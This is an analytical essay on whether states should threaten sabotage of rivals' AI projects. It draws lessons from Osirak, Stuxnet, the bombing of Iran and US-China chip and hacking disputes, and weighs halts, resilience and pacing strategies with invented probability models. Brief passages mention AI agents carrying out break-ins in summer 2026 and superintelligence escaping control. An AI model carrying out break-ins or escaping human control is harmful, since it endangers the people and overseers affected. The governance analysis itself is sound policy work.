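The superpowers threatened each other's forces without attacking them. Israel went further on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said the reactor would have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor made an Iraqi bomb more likely. She found that before the raid Iraq had explored nuclear weapons but had no firm decision to build them and no organised programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began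 a secret programme to enrich uranium and released a detained physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, to lead it. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the raid led the programme to grow from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so his figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

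Defenders of the raid argue that it closed the plutonium route and forced Iraq onto a slower one. Without it, they say, Saddam might have had a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about what Iraq did after the raid is strong, but nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. He might eventually have expelled the French and the inspectors. Even on this view, the raid delayed Iraq's programme but also made it larger and better hidden.

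Iraq continued to cooperate formally by staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitting IAEA inspectors to its declared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood. But it hid enrichment work in other buildings there, and the inspectors missed it. An AI laboratory that had suffered sabotage could similarly open one data centre to inspectors and train its most advanced models elsewhere.

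Iraq's nuclear programme ended only after a much larger war in 1991, when inspectors with far greater powers dismantled what was left. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam had ended the programme that year.

An attack does not always lead to a bigger secret effort. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another. Its project had depended heavily on North Korean help, which may have made it hard to restart, and a civil war broke out four years later. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, and then refused further visits. The raid probably delayed Syria's program much longer than the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's, but it did not make Syria more transparent.

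### Sabotage, agreement and bombing in Iran

Iran is the most informative case, because its opponents tried sabotage, sanctions, an agreement and bombing against the same nuclear programme.

The sabotage included the Stuxnet worm, which struck Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, and that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka found in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's production of enriched uranium had kept rising. Both accounts can be true if production would have risen even faster without the worm, but any estimate of the delay then depends on an assumption about how much Iran would have produced.

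After the Stuxnet sabotage, Iran let inspectors stay and kept negotiating. It also invested in its own hackers, and American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with attacks on American banks that began in late 2011. The sabotage was therefore compatible with cooperation, but it brought the kind of reprisals that would make a covert contest over AI hard to contain.

An agreement reached in July 2015 restricted the programme more than the worm had. Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. It also cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. The White House said the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

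Before the nuclear agreement with Iran, sanctions had cut the country's oil exports by about half, and Israel had threatened to bomb its nuclear sites. People who favour coercion credit this pressure with getting Iran to negotiate. But under the same pressure, Iran had increased its centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. Trita Parsi argues in *Losing an Enemy* (2017) that the talks succeeded because the Obama administration accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. The election of a more conciliatory Iranian president in 2013 also helped. Sanctions probably gave Iran's leaders a reason to seek a deal, and the American concession let them accept one without surrendering.

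President Trump tried pressure without that concession when he left the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. In November 2020 gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that called for more enrichment and less access for inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion damaged the Natanz plant, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% within a week. The renewed sanctions also contributed to these decisions, but the timing suggests that the attacks strengthened Iranians who wanted to cooperate less.

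### What the bombing of Iran achieved

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and the meeting never took place. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted twelve days. The bombing also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

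The strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

By late 2026 nobody outside Iran could say how much of that delay was left, because inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. Before the strikes, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. What happened to this material is still unknown. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a new war that began on 28 February 2026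 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

Murphy reports that in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran blames security concerns and American rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran may want to hide the uranium, or it may fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets, and outsiders can't tell which motive matters more.

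Bombing may thus have delayed Iran's programme longer than sabotage did, but it left Iran's opponents without the information they would need to know by how much. It also has not brought a settlement. Perry World House writes that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and coerce it into negotiating away its programme "have not thus far succeeded". Defenders of the strikes can fairly answer that Iran had restricted inspectors and accumulated the 60% uranium before the bombing began, so peaceful pressure was not working well either. The fairest comparison is with the 2015 agreement, which limited the programme and let inspectors monitor it until the United States withdrew.

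### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

A narrower threat may have changed China's behaviour in 2015, without any attack. For years American officials had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing companies' secrets. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreigners who profited from such thefts. In late August, a few weeks before President Xi was due in Washington, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official to negotiate, and Obama and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September.

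Under the agreement Yang and Zhang describe, neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, and both would share information and help each other investigate. The agreement was much easier to accept because it did not forbid spying for national security, so neither side had to give up espionage it considered essential.

The number of intrusions that security companies attributed to groups in China fell sharply, but most of the fall came before the agreement. FireEye, one of those companies, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that it had counted about 60 in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. It dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces.

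This timing allows several explanations. The sanctions threat could not have caused a decline that began a year earlier, though the 2014 indictments were also a form of American pressure. Xi may have been reining in officers who hacked for private profit, and so promised something he already wanted to do. Yang and Zhang also mention the reorganisation of Chinese military and cyber agencies as a possible cause. The figures count only intrusions that companies detected and traced, so part of the fall could have come from hackers becoming more careful.

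The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the U.S. National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which the Trump administration had justified partly by accusing China of stealing technology. China may never have meant to keep the agreement, or it may have seen less reason to keep it after the United States imposed penalties anyway.

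The threat of sanctions preceded the agreement and probably helped to produce it, even if it explains little of the decline. The threat was specific and had a deadline, and China could avoid the penalty by making a promise that required it to give up little. A demand to halt the most advanced AI research would require a much larger concession. Yang and Zhang treat the agreement as a precedent for the smaller aim of getting both countries to refrain from AI-assisted attacks on power grids, financial networks and other infrastructure.

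### Export controls as pressure on China

In AI, the United States has pressured China mainly through export controls. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly. Unlike MAIM's threats, these controls destroy nothing that China already owns. They are also already in force, and Washington has not publicly offered to lift them in return for any particular limit on Chinese AI.

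It is hard to say how much export controls delay China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the controls have had large gaps. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling. New American rules in November 2026 were meant to close the rental route.

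The controls may also reduce future American leverage if they lead China to make its own chips, since China would then have less to lose when Washington withholds American ones. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further restrictions to push China's companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent's remarks give this some support, since he reported that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can get with a licence, while they tried to build their own supply.

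The two governments have nevertheless taken several small steps together while the controls were in force.

| Date | Step | American pressure at the time | Relation of pressure to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI | Tighter chip rules a month earlier | Preceded it |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Chip rules in force | Accompanied it, and China complained about them there |
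| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Chip rules in force, and tighter ones about two weeks later | Accompanied it |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to a government dialogue on AI | Chip rules in force, with more possible | Accompanied it and may have encouraged it |
| September 2026 | They announce the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Chip rules in force, and American calls for a larger lead | Accompanied it |
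| November 2026 | They reach a spoken understanding on humans in military decisions | Tighter chip rules three days earlier | Preceded it |

Pressure was present at every step, so the timing of the steps doesn't show what effect it had. The table is evidence against the strongest fear about hostility, that pressure makes all cooperation impossible. It provides much less evidence about more demanding forms of cooperation, because none of these steps required either country to limit its AI development.

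### From Geneva to Washington

China and the United States understood their AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 differently. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. A government that wants better relations will expect relief from economic pressure as part of the bargain, which a government that wants a technical channel will see no reason to offer.

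In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their statement included no way to check compliance. China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute unrelated to AI had therefore stopped one official channel, yet the two presidents could still endorse a principle that required them to give up almost nothing.

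The official dialogue on AI then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without such a dialogue. Chip controls alone do not explain the lapse well, because they had not prevented the Geneva meeting. A change of American president and the trade war of 2025 also occurred during this period.

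Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, though the White House did not confirm this at the time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests one reason Beijing was interested, which is that it wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, the prospect of more pressure brought China to the talks, much as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. But according to Asia Times, commentators in China said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. Each side could therefore present the talks as a result of its own strength.

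In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they would be able to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance, CBS News reported. Even so, Xi was in Washington within two weeks, and the two governments announced the new dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both announcements. The main difference is that the White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government referred to AI.

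Bessent had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these exchanges within consultations on trade. This gives officials more to bargain with, since they can trade concessions on chips, minerals and tariffs. But a dispute about tariffs could also interrupt talks about AI accidents.

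Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so reduces the risk of accidental escalation. She warns against calling it arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. On that reading, it resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow far more than the 1972 arms control treaties.

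The AI incidents of summer 2026 may explain why the September agreement included an incident channel, but they can't explain why the leaders agreed in May to hold a dialogue, because the public learned of the incidents later.

### New chip rules and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that that account did not mention chips.

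After the summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump also said, without giving details, that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms.

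On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told the Hindustan Times that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted but still had "many options" for retaliation. The presidents were next due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

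China's patience may depend more on American politics than on anything China does about AI. The new rules followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy. An analyst told The Straits Times that Democrats would push for stricter controls once the new Congress met in January. If Washington tightens controls for reasons like these, Beijing can't expect to earn relief by behaving better on AI, and the controls lose much of their value as leverage.

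The aim of widening the American lead creates the same problem. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could relax. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the implicit target is "the larger, the better". Iran could have met conditions for ending the sanctions against it, at least between 2013 and 2018, but export controls that serve an unlimited lead have no such conditions. The controls might still gain time for American developers, but they give China little reason to accept limits.

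### What so few cases can prove

Agreements over Cuba, Iran's enrichment and commercial hacking followed threats that came with a limited demand and a reward for compliance. Attacks on nuclear sites more often left outsiders knowing less about what remained. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on fewer than ten cases, several of which involve the same countries.

We also can't know what would have happened if Osirak had been left intact in 1981, or if there had been no threat of sanctions in 2015. Comparing cases only partly solves this problem, because states tend to use pressure where relations are already bad. Suppose, for illustration, that pressure raises the chance of an agreement from 80% to 90% between rivals on fairly good terms, and from 20% to 30% between bitter ones. If states use it in two of ten mild rivalries and eight of ten bitter ones, 42% of the rivals under pressure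 will reach agreement, compared with 68% of the others. Pressure would look harmful even though it helped in both groups. If states instead make threats only when they think the other side is about to give in, pressure could look more helpful than it is.

Applying the cases to AI requires further caution. Israel attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate on anything like the scale that China or the United States could. Its attacks are therefore a poor guide to whether either country would dare to attack the other. The United States and the Soviet Union could retaliate on that scale, but they never bombed each other's weapons factories, so the Cold War shows only what threats achieve.

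AI is also harder to destroy than a centrifuge plant. Iran needed years to build its plants, but a developer can copy a trained model in hours and store it anywhere. Iran's missing uranium is a milder version of this problem, because uranium is a physical substance and Iran had a limited amount of it. But a country cut off from new chips could not quickly replace a ruined data centre.

States would also find AI harder to give up. Iran could give up most of its centrifuges without much harm to its economy, and limiting missile defences did not disrupt daily life in the superpowers, but AI is useful in almost every industry. AI's dangers might still make cooperation easier in one respect, because an AI system that escaped control could harm its own developer, whereas a state's nuclear warheads mainly threaten its enemies.

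Time may be the most important difference. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but SALT I took almost ten years. Earlier estimates of how much time deterrence could gain ranged from about eight months to three years, which would be enough for a hotline and perhaps for a deal like Iran's, but not for a process as slow as SALT. Perry World House is more hopeful about military uses of AI. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that commercial developers' testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Both points are much weaker for a race to AGI, because the danger could arise inside a laboratory before any army had adopted the system.

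## Whether deterrence is advisable

A government deciding whether to threaten sabotage has to weigh the years it might gain against a greater risk of war and some loss of cooperation. The earlier model multiplied the speed of progress towards solutions (*r*) by the time available (*T*) but left out war. To include it, let *h* be the yearly risk of a catastrophic war until dangerous AI arrives. The chance of a good outcome is then

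*P* = *e*^(−*hT*) × (1 − *e*^(−*krT*))

The first factor is the chance of avoiding war for *T* years, and the second is the chance of having adequate solutions by then. A delay lowers the first factor and raises the second.

The table shows five cases with *k*, which measures how much each unit of progress helps, set at 0.2. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | *r* | *T* | *h* | Chance of a good outcome |
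|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation alone | 1.5 | 3 years | 1% | 58% |
| Deterrence added, cooperation unharmed | 1.5 | 6 years | 2% | 74% |
| Deterrence added, all benefit of cooperation lost | 1 | 6 years | 2% | 62% |
| Deterrence added, speed of progress halved | 0.75 | 6 years | 2% | 53% |
| Cooperation that includes a two-year slowdown | 1.5 | 5 years | 1% | 74% |

Adding deterrence to cooperation breaks even when *r* is about 0.87, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the speed reached under cooperation by less than about 42%. Even if deterrence ended cooperation altogether, *r* would return to 1, and the result would still be better than with cooperation alone. In this example, deterrence does more harm than good only if secrecy also slows each country's own research.

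The less time deterrence gains, the less it can slow cooperation and still be worthwhile. Earlier estimates of the gain ranged from about eight months to three years, and the table uses the top of that range. With a gain of eight months, deterrence could slow cooperation by no more than about 12%. A three-year gain is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is no more than about 6% a year if cooperation survives, or about 3% a year if the benefit of cooperation disappears.

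An agreed two-year slowdown does as well as deterrence, with half the yearly risk of war. If deterrence could extend the total slowdown to six years at most, adding it to such an agreement would raise the chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points. The case for deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would agree to slow down without it.

The model leaves out domination by a rival, which may worry governments more than losing control of AI. But the model helps locate disagreements, because people who reach different conclusions about deterrence usually have different values of *r*, *T* or *h* in mind.

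### Whether states will threaten sabotage anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, whether or not anyone recommends it. They would therefore deny that cooperation alone is realistic. On their view, governments can choose only whether to manage deterrence, with redlines and limited responses that both sides understand, or to improvise.

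Suppose states will use sabotage in any case, so that *r* is 1 and *T* is 6, and that the risk of war is 5% a year if they improvise. The chance of a good outcome is then about 52%. If management cuts the risk of war to 2% a year, the chance rises to 62%. Management is better in this comparison, provided that discussing redlines makes war less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the legitimacy of the threats, which Rehman and colleagues had called "unilateral and coercive". They reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging a project with that aim can be a proportionate act of self-defence. This reply is reasonable if the project really is a bid for dominance, but weaker if the attacker has only guessed what a data centre is for.

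They are certainly right that states would have a motive to stop a rival that was about to dominate them, but their prediction that states would act on it is much less certain. Delaney's first two estimates imply only a 42% chance that China would both expect near-total disempowerment and respond with seriously disruptive attacks, which is too low to treat sabotage as inevitable. And if MAIM works only when leaders already believe in it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, it can't be a regime that arises regardless of what anyone says.

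Even if China would threaten American projects, the United States could respond by threatening Chinese projects, trying to make its own less frightening, or offering China a deal. The claim that sabotage is the default is therefore a good argument for emergency channels and agreed limits on retaliation, but a much weaker one for developing new means of sabotage, which managed deterrence might also require.

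### Firm support for cooperation, no verdict on threats

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put most weight on *r*. They think most of the risks they describe need solutions that several states adopt together, so a delay without cooperation would achieve little. Their doubts about deterrence mainly concern *h*, the risk of war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody has a reliable way to calibrate threats, so they are little reassured by the reply, which supporters of deterrence might make, that careful calibration would keep the danger small. They also think eventual escalation is quite plausible if states keep up their threats while better chips and algorithms weaken the regime.

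A government can't suspend judgement as two philosophers can, because refraining from threats is also a policy. In practice, the philosophers' position amounts to advising governments to pursue cooperation now and not to start threatening sabotage without a stronger reason.

Their later paper with Matthew Rendall does not change this. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. As an early step, they would bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They discuss several ways to avert a race but do not say whether deterrence is advisable.

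The later paper gives more attention to measures that need neither threats nor treaties. For example, a state could publish its solutions to alignment problems, and others would have good reason to adopt them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on capabilities would last as algorithms improve, and they suggest that steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible. In the model's terms, they would raise *r* directly and rely less on extending *T*.

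### The case for an enforced halt

MIRI's researchers expect solutions to take much longer. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a moratorium on frontier AI might have to last for decades. They recommend first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would use it when they had the political will, and the halt would last until developers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue.

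They compare this plan with three alternatives. In a US national project, the US government races to develop advanced AI and gain control over it worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. In the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which resembles MAIM, states slow AI by threatening one another's projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks. Lock-in means a lasting harmful order, such as a global authoritarian regime.

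| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher judge, without calculating the risks, that threats of sabotage would be safer than a national race in two respects but no safer with regard to war. They still consider the overall risk unacceptable.

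Barnett and Scher say such a regime is stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project within the "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If breakout took six months, a rival that needed four months to notice and three to respond would be too late. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers destroyed warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete any models that could automate AI research, though Barnett and Scher admit that it looks difficult to prove that the models have been deleted.

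Sabotage may also become harder with repeated use, because the victim learns from each attack where it is vulnerable. Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether workable methods could eventually run out. If they did, deterrence would weaken while the projects it restrained became more dangerous.

A stable balance of power would not be enough for MIRI either, because its main fear is of the technology itself. The threat of sabotage addresses one state's fear of another, but even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither sought domination, they could still rush towards superintelligence for profit.

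In the model, their pessimism amounts to a much lower *k*. If *k* is 0.02 instead of 0.2, cooperation alone gives a good outcome about 8% of the time, and adding six-year deterrence raises this only to 15%. A thirty-year halt at the same speed of research gives a good outcome 44% of the time if the risk of war is 1% a year, and 33% if it is 2%. Someone who holds this view should want a halt long enough to solve the problem and a risk of war low enough to sustain for decades, and threats alone are unlikely to provide either.

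But if safety researchers ran out of useful work after ten years, the remaining twenty years would only add danger. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits, and would not be a complete strategy.

The case for building the Off Switch is stronger than the case for using it soon. Its proponents point out that it could also help against terrorism and sudden shifts in power, so governments that doubt the danger of misaligned AI might still want it. But a country that installs an off-switch has to trust that others won't use it to cripple its economy. An enforced halt is the best choice if making AI safe will take decades, safety research can continue during the halt, and the major powers can agree on who controls the switch.

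### Stability without sabotage

Mazarr rejects the premise, shared by MAIM and the halt, that superintelligence is likely to arrive as a sharp break. He expects it to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields. He thinks that biology and strategic decisions are too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains, and that scientific discoveries will still take time to test and turn into products. No country could then gain total domination in a single moment, so no rival would have a good reason to attack.

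On this view, the main danger is a long series of separate incidents, such as an engineered disease or an attack on infrastructure. Mazarr's strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", centres on making society able to withstand them. He also wants the United States to watch foreign AI closely, stay roughly level with its rivals, and use new capabilities with restraint. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They aim to avoid strategic disaster at whatever pace AI develops and to preserve options for later leaders, rather than to win a race or slow AI down.

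Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also see stability among rivals as a condition for wider work on AI, and they call for a security architecture that provides enough of it.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues support deterring the aggressive use of AI, whereas MAIM would deter its development. Mazarr wants each country to be able to retaliate in many ways, so that no state thinks it could get away with an attack aided by superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter wars that AI might cause. Deterring aggressive use may prevent a war, but it does not give researchers extra years.

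This limits how much the RAND strategies could achieve in the model. If cooperation has a 58% chance of success when the risk of war is 1% a year, removing that risk raises the chance to only 59%. If the risk were 10% a year, removing it would raise the chance from 44% to 59%. Resilience can also increase *r*, because stronger hospitals and better cybersecurity are social solutions. But they would not help much against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

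The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 fit Mazarr's expectation of serious but separate incidents. We can't tell from them whether a much larger incident will follow. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment.

Two parts of his strategy are also in tension, since he wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its own AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both countries would know less about each other, and inspectors would find any agreement harder to verify. Resilience without sabotage or a slowdown is the best choice if AI's dangers accumulate gradually, societies can recover from each of them, and threats would cause more wars than they prevented.

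### Slowing down behind a lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei would gain time differently. In September 2026 he called for democracies to hold a large lead over their rivals, and he would use that lead to let them slow down. He would keep rivals behind by denying them technology, without needing to threaten their laboratories.

The democracies' lead is central to Dario Amodei's view of geopolitics. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his plan for democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access to them and tighten controls on chip exports. Anthropic credits existing controls with helping to preserve the democracies' large advantage in computing power. It competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from tighter controls, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

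In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. Pacing could help, because a slowdown would give legislators as well as engineers more time. If Chinese developers could not follow so closely, American developers might have a lead of just over a year. But even that is little time for solving technical problems, and less adequate still for passing laws.

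A lead of one year would raise *T* from 3 to 4 in the model. If the risk of war stayed at 1% a year and progress returned to the speed it has without cooperation, the chance of a good outcome would be 53%, lower than with cooperation alone. If *r* rose to about 1.14, pacing would break even. Companies could plausibly raise *r* that much by moving engineers to safety work, but only if they used the lead for safety rather than to sell better products.

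The larger problem is that China may conclude the United States wants to dominate it if it hears the American aim described as the largest possible lead. Fear of American domination would raise *h*, and export controls might also make China less willing to share safety research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending America's lead to buy time and increase its leverage, along with faster work on verification and on helping society recover from disruptions. Governments could work on verification and resilience under almost any strategy, but extending the lead is not low-regret if it persuades China to race.

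Pacing behind a lead is the best option if the lead is long enough to solve the necessary problems, if the leader really slows down, and if its rivals believe it will not use its advantage against them. Offering to share the benefits of AI or to accept reciprocal limits would make this easier for rivals to believe. Without such an offer, China would have to trust an American promise that would matter most when China could no longer enforce it.

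### Threats as a route to joint control

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a strategy proposed in 2026, uses threats to bring states into a shared international organisation. The organisation would place most frontier computing power in a few closely watched facilities and develop advanced AI there. It would begin with strong executive powers like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recently warring countries under joint authority in the 1950s. Member states could later run the resulting AI systems for approved purposes.

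No government or official would have sole control over stopping dangerous work. The organisation could cut off a member's access to models or chips, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut down a computing site remotely. As a last resort, a powerful state could attack the facilities, which would be far from cities. This arrangement is meant to keep the organisation from becoming a tyranny, since states could still stop it if someone took it over.

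Joint control addresses a weakness in ordinary MAIM. Two states with equally capable AI could still compete over how aggressively they used it, replacing officials, soldiers and workers with machines to avoid falling behind. If the organisation monitored how its members used AI as well as how they developed it, members would have less reason to give up human control. They could also do much more safety research together.

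The difficult part is getting reluctant governments to accept joint control. Willing countries, such as France and Britain, would announce in advance which developments might lead them to intervene, so that the others came to see joint control as safer. The most important holdouts would probably be the United States and China. A European threat against American data centres seems unlikely to improve cooperation with Washington, and it would achieve nothing if nobody believed it.

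An invented example shows how much depends on the transition. Suppose two years of pressure carry a 5% yearly risk of war. If the pressure succeeds, it brings eight more years with a 1% yearly risk and *r* at 1.5, and the chance of a good outcome is about 79%. If it fails, the race lasts three years in total without cooperation, the third year carries a 2% risk of war, and the chance of a good outcome is about 40%. The pressure would have to succeed at least 45% of the time to beat cooperation alone, and at least 86% of the time to beat ordinary deterrence that left cooperation unharmed.

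The low threshold for shutting down a site is also a compromise, because a majority would find it hard to protect a dangerous project, but a minority could disrupt a safe one for political reasons. Multi-sovereign deterrence is best if states would accept joint control in return for safety from one another, if pressure could bring in the leading powers without a war, and if the members could prevent abuse of the off-switches. Even a government that believed these conditions held would have reason to try persuasion first, because the institution would not work without its members' trust.

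### Threats first or agreement first

Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with the capabilities states already have and move to international verification later. They point out that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, which is an important advantage if AI is advancing faster than diplomacy. Threats may also be more effective now than after developers have hidden or hardened their projects.

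States that start with threats may never get to a shared Off Switch. Barnett and Scher ask what could move them from one to the other, and suggest credible promises of non-aggression and shared benefits as possibilities. They would also like early agreements against secret or hardened projects, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. They warn that without these agreements, countries may be unable to trust each other not to develop AI in secret. Some cooperation might therefore have to come before deterrence can work.

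Starting with deterrence is best if four conditions hold: rivals would refuse meaningful limits without pressure; the threat of sabotage is credible now; states could build a verification system before better algorithms made small, hidden projects dangerous; and the threats would reduce cooperation by less than the break-even calculation allows. China's reported rejection of a slowdown gives some support to the first condition, but nobody has shown that the other three hold.

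If states started with cooperation, they would agree on the rules before deciding how to punish violations. They could begin with incident reports and shared tests, move on to inspections, and then accept common off-switches or automatic penalties. Any force would then be used to enforce limits that both sides had chosen. In the first table, the agreed slowdown gains time without doubling the risk of war, which suggests how valuable this approach could be.

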